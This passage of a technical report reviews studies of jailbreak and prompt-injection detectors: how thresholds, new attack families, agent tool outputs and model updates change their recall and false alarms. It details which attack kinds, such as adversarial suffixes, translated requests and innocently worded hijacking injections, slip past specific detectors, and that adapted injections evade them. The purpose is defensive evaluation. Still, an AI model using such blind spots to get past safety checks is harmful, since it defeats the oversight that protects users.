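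| GradSafe | Llama-3 | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| GradSafe | Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| GradSafe | Vicuna | 26.0% | 74.4% | 41.0% |

The high recall under the Dolly thresholds depended on flagging many ordinary users. GradSafe's false-positive rate was highest on Mistral, and correcting it there cut recall by more than half. HiddenDetect's threshold on Mistral, by contrast, had been too high, and resetting it raised recall from 3.7% to 9.4%.

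Resetting the threshold improved precision. If 1% of inputs were attacks, the linear probe on Llama-2 would have a precision of about 4.6% at the Dolly threshold and about 15% at the ToxicChat threshold, where its false-positive rate was 4.0%. The operator would catch a quarter fewer attacks and get a fifth as many false alarms. Most operators would probably accept this, but they would be giving up recall for precision, as the example with normal distributions predicts.

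Recall also falls somewhat more than that example suggests. If the probe's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, cutting false positives from 19.8% to 4.0% would lower recall from 95.4% to about 78%, but it actually fell to 70.5%. The extra loss occurs because the probe detects almost nothing from some of the twelve families at the new threshold, which the average doesn't show.

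### Recall for different types of attack

With its threshold re-set to a 5% budget, MTK caught between 55% and 74% of attacks on average, depending on the model. Its recall for individual types of attack ranged from almost nothing to 100%:

| Type of attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with an adversarial suffix | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into a less common language | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
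| Templates evolved by automated search | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| Request split into parts | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average over all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

Every entry in the first five rows has an AUROC of at least 0.85, so AUROC is little help in spotting the gaps. MTK misses nearly all translated attacks on Llama-2, but an operator who tested it only on Llama-3 might conclude that it handles them well.

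The most extreme case is the suffix attack on Llama-3, the first part's example of threshold failure, where MTK's recall was 0.2%. If attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to a recall of about 55% at MTK's actual false-positive rate of 3.2%.

Clustered scores also make recall depend on which benign prompts are used to set the threshold. On Llama-2, recall for the suffix attack jumps from 11.4% to 100% over a narrow range of thresholds. Two operators who followed the same procedure with different samples of 200 benign prompts could by chance set thresholds on opposite sides of that jump and get very different recall. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the failure on Llama-3 as more stable.

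The published prompts for this attack all share one request, so the result might have been specific to it. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffixes therefore caused most of the misses.

Detectors other than MTK also have this problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but recall below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Without the suffix attack, nine combinations remain, and the translation attack accounts for eight of them.

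### A stricter budget

A 5% budget is too generous for most products with many users. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a budget of 1%. The results for Llama-2 are:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 5% budget | Mean recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
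| Perplexity baseline | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The perplexity baseline caught more attacks at this budget than MTK or HiddenDetect, although its AUROC was not far above chance. It detects little except unnatural text, but it gives such text very high scores and caught all of the suffix attacks that the four internal detectors missed. At a 1% budget, the best result for an internal detector on any of the four models was a mean recall of 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3.

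Liang and colleagues saw a similar collapse among detectors for models that accept images. At a 1% false-positive rate, most of the rival methods they tested had recall close to zero. GradSafe and HiddenDetect did moderately well, but their results varied with the model and the attack.

### Changing the reference data

When the drawbacks of moving the threshold are too great, an operator can try to change the scores instead. MTK's score depends on its stored reference prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful references with prompts that resembled the suffix attack. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. After each replacement, they refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold to a 5% budget.

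| Protected model | Suffix attack: control | Suffix attack: new references | Other eleven families: control | Other eleven families: new references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised recall on the suffix attack from near zero to 100%, but lowered it by six or seven points on the other attack families. On Llama-2, recall on the suffix attack also rose, with no loss on the other families compared with the control. On Mistral, recall fell for the suffix attack and collapsed for all the other families.

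The reason is that MTK's anomaly detector measures departures from the normal pattern of ranks in either direction. On the three models where MTK usually missed the suffix attack, the attack prompts had fewer harmful references near them than benign prompts did. Adding similar prompts to the harmful references changes that number, but it also changes the ranks of every other input, and therefore the benign scores that determine the threshold.

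Even random changes to the reference set can affect recall. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference set for Mistral and kept the test prompts the same, recall for the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Across their experiments, however, the differences between reference sets were not always larger than the uncertainty from sampling test prompts. MTK's default random seeds also gave unusually good results, ranking first out of 50 runs by mean AUROC on three of the models and second on Llama-2.

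Several limits make these figures unreliable as estimates for current products. The four models date from 2023 and 2024. The attacks are published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect themselves and ported GradSafe to three of the models, which may have weakened both. Recall here counts every flagged attack prompt, even if it would not have produced anything harmful. These limits mostly affect the recall figures. The finding about false positives does not depend on the attacks, and studies of other detectors and other kinds of traffic support it.

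### Conversations and long prompts

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure when they applied GradSafe to whole conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. They scored every run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They chose the threshold with the best F1 on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 183 benign conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That threshold flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations and 90.9% of 2,000 conversations from WildChat.

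The ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.76. Resetting the threshold to allow 10% false positives on WildChat would give a recall of about 40%. Scoring each message separately raises this to 51%, which is still poor for such a high false positive rate.

Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or other text that looked adversarial. Sheta and colleagues kept them as benign examples, so the 90.9% is somewhat too high. But a handful of mislabelled conversations could not explain the rise from 8.7%.

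The generated conversations were also short, mostly with two user messages, and a detector that keeps the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each score had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the false alarm rate would be 4% for conversations with two scores and 18% for those with ten. These extra chances were probably not the main cause here, because the threshold from generated conversations still flagged about 91% of WildChat when Sheta and colleagues scored all of the user's messages as a single text, without taking a maximum.

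Prompt length mattered more in experiments by Kramár and colleagues, who chose thresholds for probes on short prompts, then tested them on benign coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
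|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token weighted average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

(A head is one of several scoring components that a probe learns and adds together.) All of these probes looked acceptable on short benign prompts. On long prompts, averaging across tokens diluted short harmful requests so much that they were missed, while taking the highest token score flagged most harmless codebases. The probe in the last row averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. Its scores changed much less with length, so a threshold set on short prompts remained usable on long ones. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further experiments. Designing a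 score to stay stable under an expected shift can therefore avoid much of the trade-off of moving the threshold afterwards.

### New tasks and tool outputs

AI agents create another kind of benign traffic. An agent calls tools, such as a calendar or a banking system, and a detector may screen each result for prompt injections before the agent reads it. These results are often short structured records that look little like the prose in many detectors' training data.

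In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen publicly released injection detectors on benign tool outputs. To ensure the outputs were benign, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

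A single false alarm can stop an agent's whole task, so false alarms disrupt users more than one would expect from these rates. ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69% of the AgentDojo tasks at least once.

Raising the threshold would not fix this detector, which caught 0.5% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% at the same false-positive rate and flagged no benign AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. Liu chose the 1% thresholds on the same benign data he used for testing, so both recall figures are slightly inflated.

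Detectors that produced many false positives on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but false positives on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on the agent benchmarks. An operator can therefore get some idea of how often a detector will produce false positives by measuring them on a sample of traffic similar to their own.

A threshold that produces no false positives in calibration can still produce them when traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail for agents whose calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. If those replies were a random sample of future traffic, the true rate would very likely be below 2%. On new legitimate tasks, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Raising the threshold during calibration had also reduced detections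 for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the operator would have lost most of the recall without getting the expected false-positive rate. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the source material had changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Liu's experiments show that changing the format of a text alone can change a detector's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. AgentDojo presents tool outputs as lists of labelled fields. Removing the labels lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default threshold, while recall stayed at about 74%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the source of a text. Changing this tag from "other" to "tool_result" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

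These changes take an operator almost no effort, and at the default threshold they reduced PIGuard's false alarms without lowering its recall. The benefit was much smaller when false positives were limited to 1%. Under that limit, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the injections in AgentDojo with the labels removed, compared with 2.1% before.

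## What happens to a fixed threshold when attacks change

When attacks change, a classifier with a threshold set on benign examples can keep its false-positive rate within its target and still lose most of its recall. The threshold is calculated only from benign scores, so it stays the same whatever attackers send.

The earlier example with normal distributions shows two ways this can happen. Benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. Suppose attackers switch to a new technique that gets lower scores, while benign scores stay the same.

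| Attack scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall | False-positive rate needed for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (mean 2.5, standard deviation 1) | 0.96 | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Lower and widely spread (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 44% |
| Lower and clustered (mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.25) | 0.93 | 5% | 28% | 10% |

Recall falls by about the same amount in both new cases, but lowering the threshold can recover it without too many extra false positives only when the attacks are clustered. The operator may not notice either change. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a fall in recall from 80% to 26% lowers the share of traffic flagged from 5.08% to 5.02%.

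In Shire and Kim's tests, the small encoder DistilBERT caught 99.9% of injections with medical vocabulary but only 43.5% of those with programming vocabulary at the same threshold. The 43.5% figure is an average over five training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

Lowering the threshold sometimes recovers the missed attacks. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guardrail with a default threshold of 0.25. It caught every attack from two well-known families at that setting, but a third, DrAttack, scored so low that the best threshold for it was 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a threshold this low may also block more harmless prompts. An operator who had tested only the first two families would have had no reason to choose 0.03.

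### Frozen thresholds on new kinds of attack

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how well thresholds set on one benchmark work on others. Biswas tested three released prompt-injection detectors, all text encoders: ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The fourth detector was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether a text contains an injection. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as opposed to "No".

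For each detector, Biswas scored 399 benign prompts from a public dataset by the company deepset and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, for a false-positive rate of 1%. The encoders' thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. Only four prompts scored above each threshold, so even for traffic just like deepset's, sampling error leaves the true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

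Biswas then froze the thresholds and applied them to five test sets:

- **Direct injections:** 263 standalone attacks from the same deepset dataset, which serve as the baseline.
- **Harmful indirect injections:** 60 emails and tables that contain an instruction to insert a scam or misinformation.
- **Hijacking indirect injections:** 150 emails and tables with an instruction that changes the model's output without adding harmful content, for example by switching the language.
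- **Jailbreaks:** 396 standalone prompts.
- **Trigger words:** 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections.

The emails and tables come from BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which also supplied 778 harmless documents. The next table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with its AUROC in brackets.

| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
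|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% (0.882) | 53.2% (0.942) | 83.7% (0.777) | 31.2% (0.960) |
| Harmful indirect injections | 65.0% (0.444) | 21.7% (0.894) | 90.0% (0.694) | 46.7% (0.929) |
| Hijacking indirect injections | 69.3% (0.424) | 69.3% (0.625) | 96.7% (0.585) | 80.5% (0.909) |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% (0.986) | 1.0% (0.993) | 8.3% (0.955) | 8.1% (0.961) |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. All four detectors did much better on jailbreaks than on the baseline attacks, so a new kind of attack does not always lower recall. Biswas also trained a classifier to distinguish each new set of attacks from the deepset attacks. It separated all of them almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks, so how different the attacks looked did not predict how many the detectors missed.

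False-positive rates did not hold steady either, because the benign inputs changed too:

| Harmless inputs flagged | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from the jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Prompts with trigger words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

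ProtectAI blocked nearly half of the harmless prompts that contained trigger words and missed most of the indirect injections. The judge is the clearest case of recall collapsing without a rise in false positives. It flagged 0.1% of harmless documents but missed 80.5% of hijacking injections.

Many of the missed injections worked when they reached a model. Biswas ran the indirect injections against two small Qwen models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. Injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed between 53% and 68% of the injections that worked, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed at least 97%.

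Biswas also tested 91 injections after adapting them to evade the detectors. Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, and ProtectAI's from 64.8% to 86.8%. But adaptation also reduced the share of injections that worked on the target model, from 38.5% to 15.4% for the versions aimed at Prompt Guard and to 19.8% for those aimed at ProtectAI. Against either detector, about one adapted injection in six both evaded detection and worked.

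### Whether a new threshold would have helped

For the three encoders, Biswas reports what happens after re-setting the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless emails and tables. Recall got worse:

| Detector | Indirect injections | Missed at the deepset threshold | Missed after re-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Hijacking | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Harmful | 21.7% | 68.3% |
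| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Hijacking | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Hijacking | 96.7% | 100% |

ProtectAI failed to rank injections above harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.42 to 0.44, so harmless documents scored higher more often than not. At the deepset threshold, it flagged 39.7% of harmless documents but only 30.7% of hijacking injections, which is worse than random. Biswas attributes the encoders' misses to their training, which taught them to respond to harmful wording, whereas a hijacking instruction can be worded innocently.

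The larger Prompt Guard ranked harmful injections fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.894. At the deepset threshold, it caught 78.3% of them but also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. Limiting false positives to 1% would reduce its recall to 31.7%.

The judge's failure looks more like a threshold problem. Its AUROC for hijacking injections was 0.909, and Biswas concludes that only the frozen threshold was wrong. The threshold was too strict for these documents, since its false-positive rate was only a tenth of the allowed 1%. But Biswas did not report the judge's recall after resetting the threshold, and a high AUROC does not show that recall would improve much.

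If the judge's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would mean a recall of about 33% at a 1% false-positive rate and about 60% at 5%. The larger Prompt Guard, with a similar AUROC, had 31.7% recall on harmful injections, close to the 33% estimate. A new threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would therefore probably raise the judge's recall from 19.5% but still miss most hijacking injections. The gain could be much larger if the attacks cluster just below the old threshold, as one family of attacks did for a detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

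The choice of benign data also affects recall, even when the attacks and their scores stay the same. When Biswas set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on deepset's benign prompts, ProtectAI missed 54.8% of the direct injections. It missed 82.5% of the same attacks when he set the threshold on emails and tables, and 95.4% when he set it on the prompts with trigger words.

### How confident the misses are

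Biswas's main claim is that when these detectors miss an attack, they are nearly certain that it is safe. The evidence is a new metric, severity:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks i in M

Here M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of attack with at least ten misses. Biswas concludes that changes in the attacks affect how often the detectors miss but not how confidently.

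The low thresholds produce most of this result. A missed attack scores below the threshold τ, so severity is at least 1 − τ. If the missed attacks' scores were spread evenly between 0 and τ, severity would be 1 − τ/2.

| Detector | Threshold | Minimum severity | Severity with evenly spread scores | Reported severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.999 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 |
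| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.990–0.996 |

Biswas acknowledges this minimum and responds that the missed attacks scored well below the threshold on average, by a factor of two to thirty. Scores spread evenly below the threshold would give a factor of two. The larger gaps show that many missed attacks scored close to zero, but the threshold rule ensures that almost all benign deepset prompts also score below 0.03. A score of 0.002 is therefore little indication of how an attack compares with harmless text.

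Severity also changes if a developer rescales the scores without changing any decision. Temperature scaling with T = 3 would turn a score of 0.002 into 0.11 and the threshold of 0.004 into 0.14. The detector would miss the same attacks, but the severity of an attack that originally scored 0.002 would drop from 0.998 to 0.89.

Differences between very low scores can still be useful. When Shire and Kim lowered ProtectAI's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, its recall on their test data rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but the share of harmless security-related prompts it flagged also rose, from 21.6% to 32.2%.

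Biswas argues that sending uncertain inputs to a human reviewer would not catch these misses, because their scores do not look uncertain. That is true if reviewers see only inputs that score near 0.5. Sending them inputs that score just below the threshold instead would catch some of the missed attacks. But this has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and reviewers would also receive many harmless inputs.

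The average score of all attacks is more informative, because the threshold does not limit it. Biswas reports the calibration error on attacks alone, which equals 1 minus this average. For the larger Prompt Guard, the error was 0.059 on jailbreaks and 0.997 on hijacking injections, so the average scores were about 0.94 and 0.003. The detector's scores therefore depended heavily on the kind of attack.

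### Calibration error when attacks are rare

Biswas's argument is sounder on the usual calibration error, which pools attacks and benign inputs and weights each group of similarly scored inputs by its size. If a detector gives m attacks scores near zero in a test set of N inputs, those attacks can add at most about m/N to the pooled error. Adding enough benign inputs makes this contribution arbitrarily small, even though the detector still misses the same attacks.

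On harmful indirect injections, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled error of 0.062, low enough to appear well calibrated, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. A useless detector that scored every input zero would do almost as well, with a pooled error of 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the useless detector's pooled error would be 0.001.

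To find out how many attacks get through, an operator has to measure recall at the actual threshold for each kind of attack, because recall can't be inferred from the error on attacks alone. The larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.907 but still caught 78.3% of these injections, because its threshold was only 0.004. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have some error on attacks alone, since attacks that resemble harmless text should not all score 1.

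### Testing on datasets left out of training

Classifiers often look better in testing than in use because their test data comes from the same sources as their training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this. The developer trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, treating two closely related ones as a single dataset. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out each dataset in turn gave 0.912. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

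A probe trained on some prompts from a dataset can do well on the rest by recognising the dataset's style. This is easiest when the dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, as most of these do, but an average gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both. Fomin found that a simple classifier using the same activations as the probe could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy.

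At a threshold of 0.5, recall on unfamiliar attack datasets ranged from 42.8% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 98.9% for InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs. False-positive rates on unfamiliar harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% for Dolly's instructions to 17.4% for Enron's emails.

Changing the threshold could have fixed only part of the problem. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. On the pooled data, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. Part of the drop in AUROC may also come from differences in scale, because the pooled AUROC compares scores from separately trained probes.

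F1 overstates the benefit of changing the threshold. The 0.5 threshold reduced F1 the most on BIPIA, to 17 points below its best value. About 95% of Fomin's BIPIA examples are attacks, so flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.976. The probe's AUROC on BIPIA was only 0.655, so a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag many harmless documents.

Fomin's comparison at different false-positive rates is more useful to an operator:

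| False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool outputs | Attempts to extract secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |
| 6.8% (threshold of 0.5) | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 99.2% | 79.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, so most operators would need a higher threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it caught fewer than half of the attacks of each kind. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making the probe generalise better, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

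*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether one threshold suits many datasets. The test first sets a shared threshold that gives an overall false-positive rate of 1%. It then finds, for each dataset, the threshold that gives the same rate on that dataset alone. The more these thresholds differ from the shared one, the worse the shared threshold transfers.

In Goehausen and Sousa's tests of Gate, a commercial detector, the shared threshold failed on BIPIA. Gate's F1 was 80.2% at that threshold, but 91.9%, with no false positives, at a threshold chosen for the dataset. On ILION-Bench, a set of prompts with a role-playing structure, changing the threshold involved a trade-off. F1 rose from 74.6% to 83.6%, but the new threshold gave a false-positive rate of 7.9%. The gains are somewhat overstated because the new thresholds were chosen on the same examples used to measure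 F1, and the BIPIA sample had only 125 examples. Gate had also been trained on other examples from both datasets, so this was an easier test than Fomin's.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a larger drop. It tests ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

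Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because over a third of the public prompts were harmless, while only ten of the new ones were. That difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, however, because its recall also fell, judging by Young's figures, from about 90% on the public prompts to about a third on the new ones.

The new prompts hide their purpose behind business, research or personal reasons, and some of the labels are debatable. Young's examples of attacks include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign. A guard model that allows these prompts is not clearly wrong. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

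Young suggests that the guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but cannot rule out other explanations. Since Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, the drop does not show how quickly real attacks change. Ten months of real jailbreaks, covered later, give better evidence of that speed.

These results don't show whether a new threshold would have helped, because Young recorded the guards' written verdicts and not their scores. A lower threshold might help an overly permissive guard such as Llama Guard 3 8B, which allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. It would help less against attacks that closely resemble ordinary customer questions, because catching them would mean blocking many real questions too.

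## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model changes

A model update can change a classifier's scores even if users and attackers send the same text as before. The update may change the activations that a frozen probe reads from the protected model, or it may replace the classifier with a new version that scores text on a different scale.

### How an update moves a probe's scores

Before any conversion to a probability, a linear probe's score is s(x) = w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the activation vector for input x. If a model update changes that vector by δ(x), the score changes by w·δ(x), so changes perpendicular to w do not affect the score.

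Over many inputs, the new score s′ relates to the old one as

s′(x) = a + c·s(x) + e(x)

The constant a shifts every score by the same amount, and c stretches or compresses the scores. The last term, e(x), varies from input to input in a way that does not follow from the old score, and it changes the order of the inputs.

The earlier example of normal distributions with means of 0 and 2.5 shows the effect of each, now with a threshold of 2.326, which flags 1% of benign inputs.

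| Change to the scores | False-positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | AUROC | Recall after re-setting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 | 57% |
| Shift: add 0.5 to every score | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 | 57% |
| Stretch: multiply every score by 1.5 | 6.0% | 83% | 0.96 | 57% |
| Scramble: add random noise with standard deviation 1 | 5.0% | 55% | 0.89 | 29% |

If c is positive, a new threshold fully repairs a shift or a stretch, which are threshold failures, but it cannot repair scrambling, which is a ranking failure. All three changes raise the false-positive rate several times over, so an operator cannot tell from that rate alone which one has occurred.

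An update that raises benign scores more than attack scores also worsens the ranking, just as a change in benign traffic can.

### Released updates at a 1% false-positive rate

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a separate study from *PIDS-Bench*, measured how real model updates affect a frozen probe and threshold. It used 16 updates between public models of up to nine billion parameters. Two of the updates were each used with two datasets, making 18 cases in total.

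For each case, they trained linear probes on the older model, using harmful and benign prompts from the Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix datasets. They chose the layer and regularisation strength by AUROC on held-out prompts, then set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same test prompts through the newer model and scored them. To reduce the effect of sampling, they repeated the measurement with 1,000 different splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

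They tested seven of the 16 updates with raw prompts and the other nine mostly with prompts in the models' chat format. All seven raw-prompt updates started from a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions. In six, the newer model was the instruction-tuned version, and in the seventh it was a newer base model. Eight of the nine chat-format updates were later steps, such as a new release of an instruction-tuned model, and one started from a base model. The table gives eight of the 18 cases.

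| Update | Data | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
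| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the worst case, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4-fold increase is an average of individual ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.) The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. The probe also lost half its recall in that update, but an operator monitoring only user complaints would have noticed just the drop in false positives.

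AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 16 updates, so a check based on AUROC would have passed all of them, including the one that halved recall and the one that multiplied false alarms by 15.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases with raw-prompt updates, but doubled or halved in only three of the nine chat-format cases. Shire and Kim warn against attributing this difference to the kind of update, because the prompt format also differed. When they read activations at the last token of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, different updates disrupted the false-positive rate.

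Setting the thresholds for a higher false-positive rate of 5% helped somewhat, but the actual rate still at least doubled in five cases and fell by at least half in one.

### Shift and stretch in real updates

To find out what kind of movement caused these changes, Shire and Kim only shifted and stretched the old scores of the benign prompts to match the mean and standard deviation measured after the update, then calculated the false-positive rate from the adjusted scores. Across nine chat-format updates, each with probes at seven layers, this matched the real change within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. A shift alone came that close in 46 cases.

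Many of those 63 rates had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. Of the 22 that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, shift and stretch together accounted for 17, and a shift alone accounted for nine. In the raw-prompt updates, shift and stretch together accounted for 103 of 120, and a shift alone for 32. An operator who corrected only the average score would usually have left the false-positive rate far from its target.

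This calculation uses benign scores from after the update, so it explains the change but does not predict it. It also would not show whether individual benign prompts had swapped ranks. The stable AUROC is better evidence that the updates did not make attacks harder to distinguish from benign inputs.

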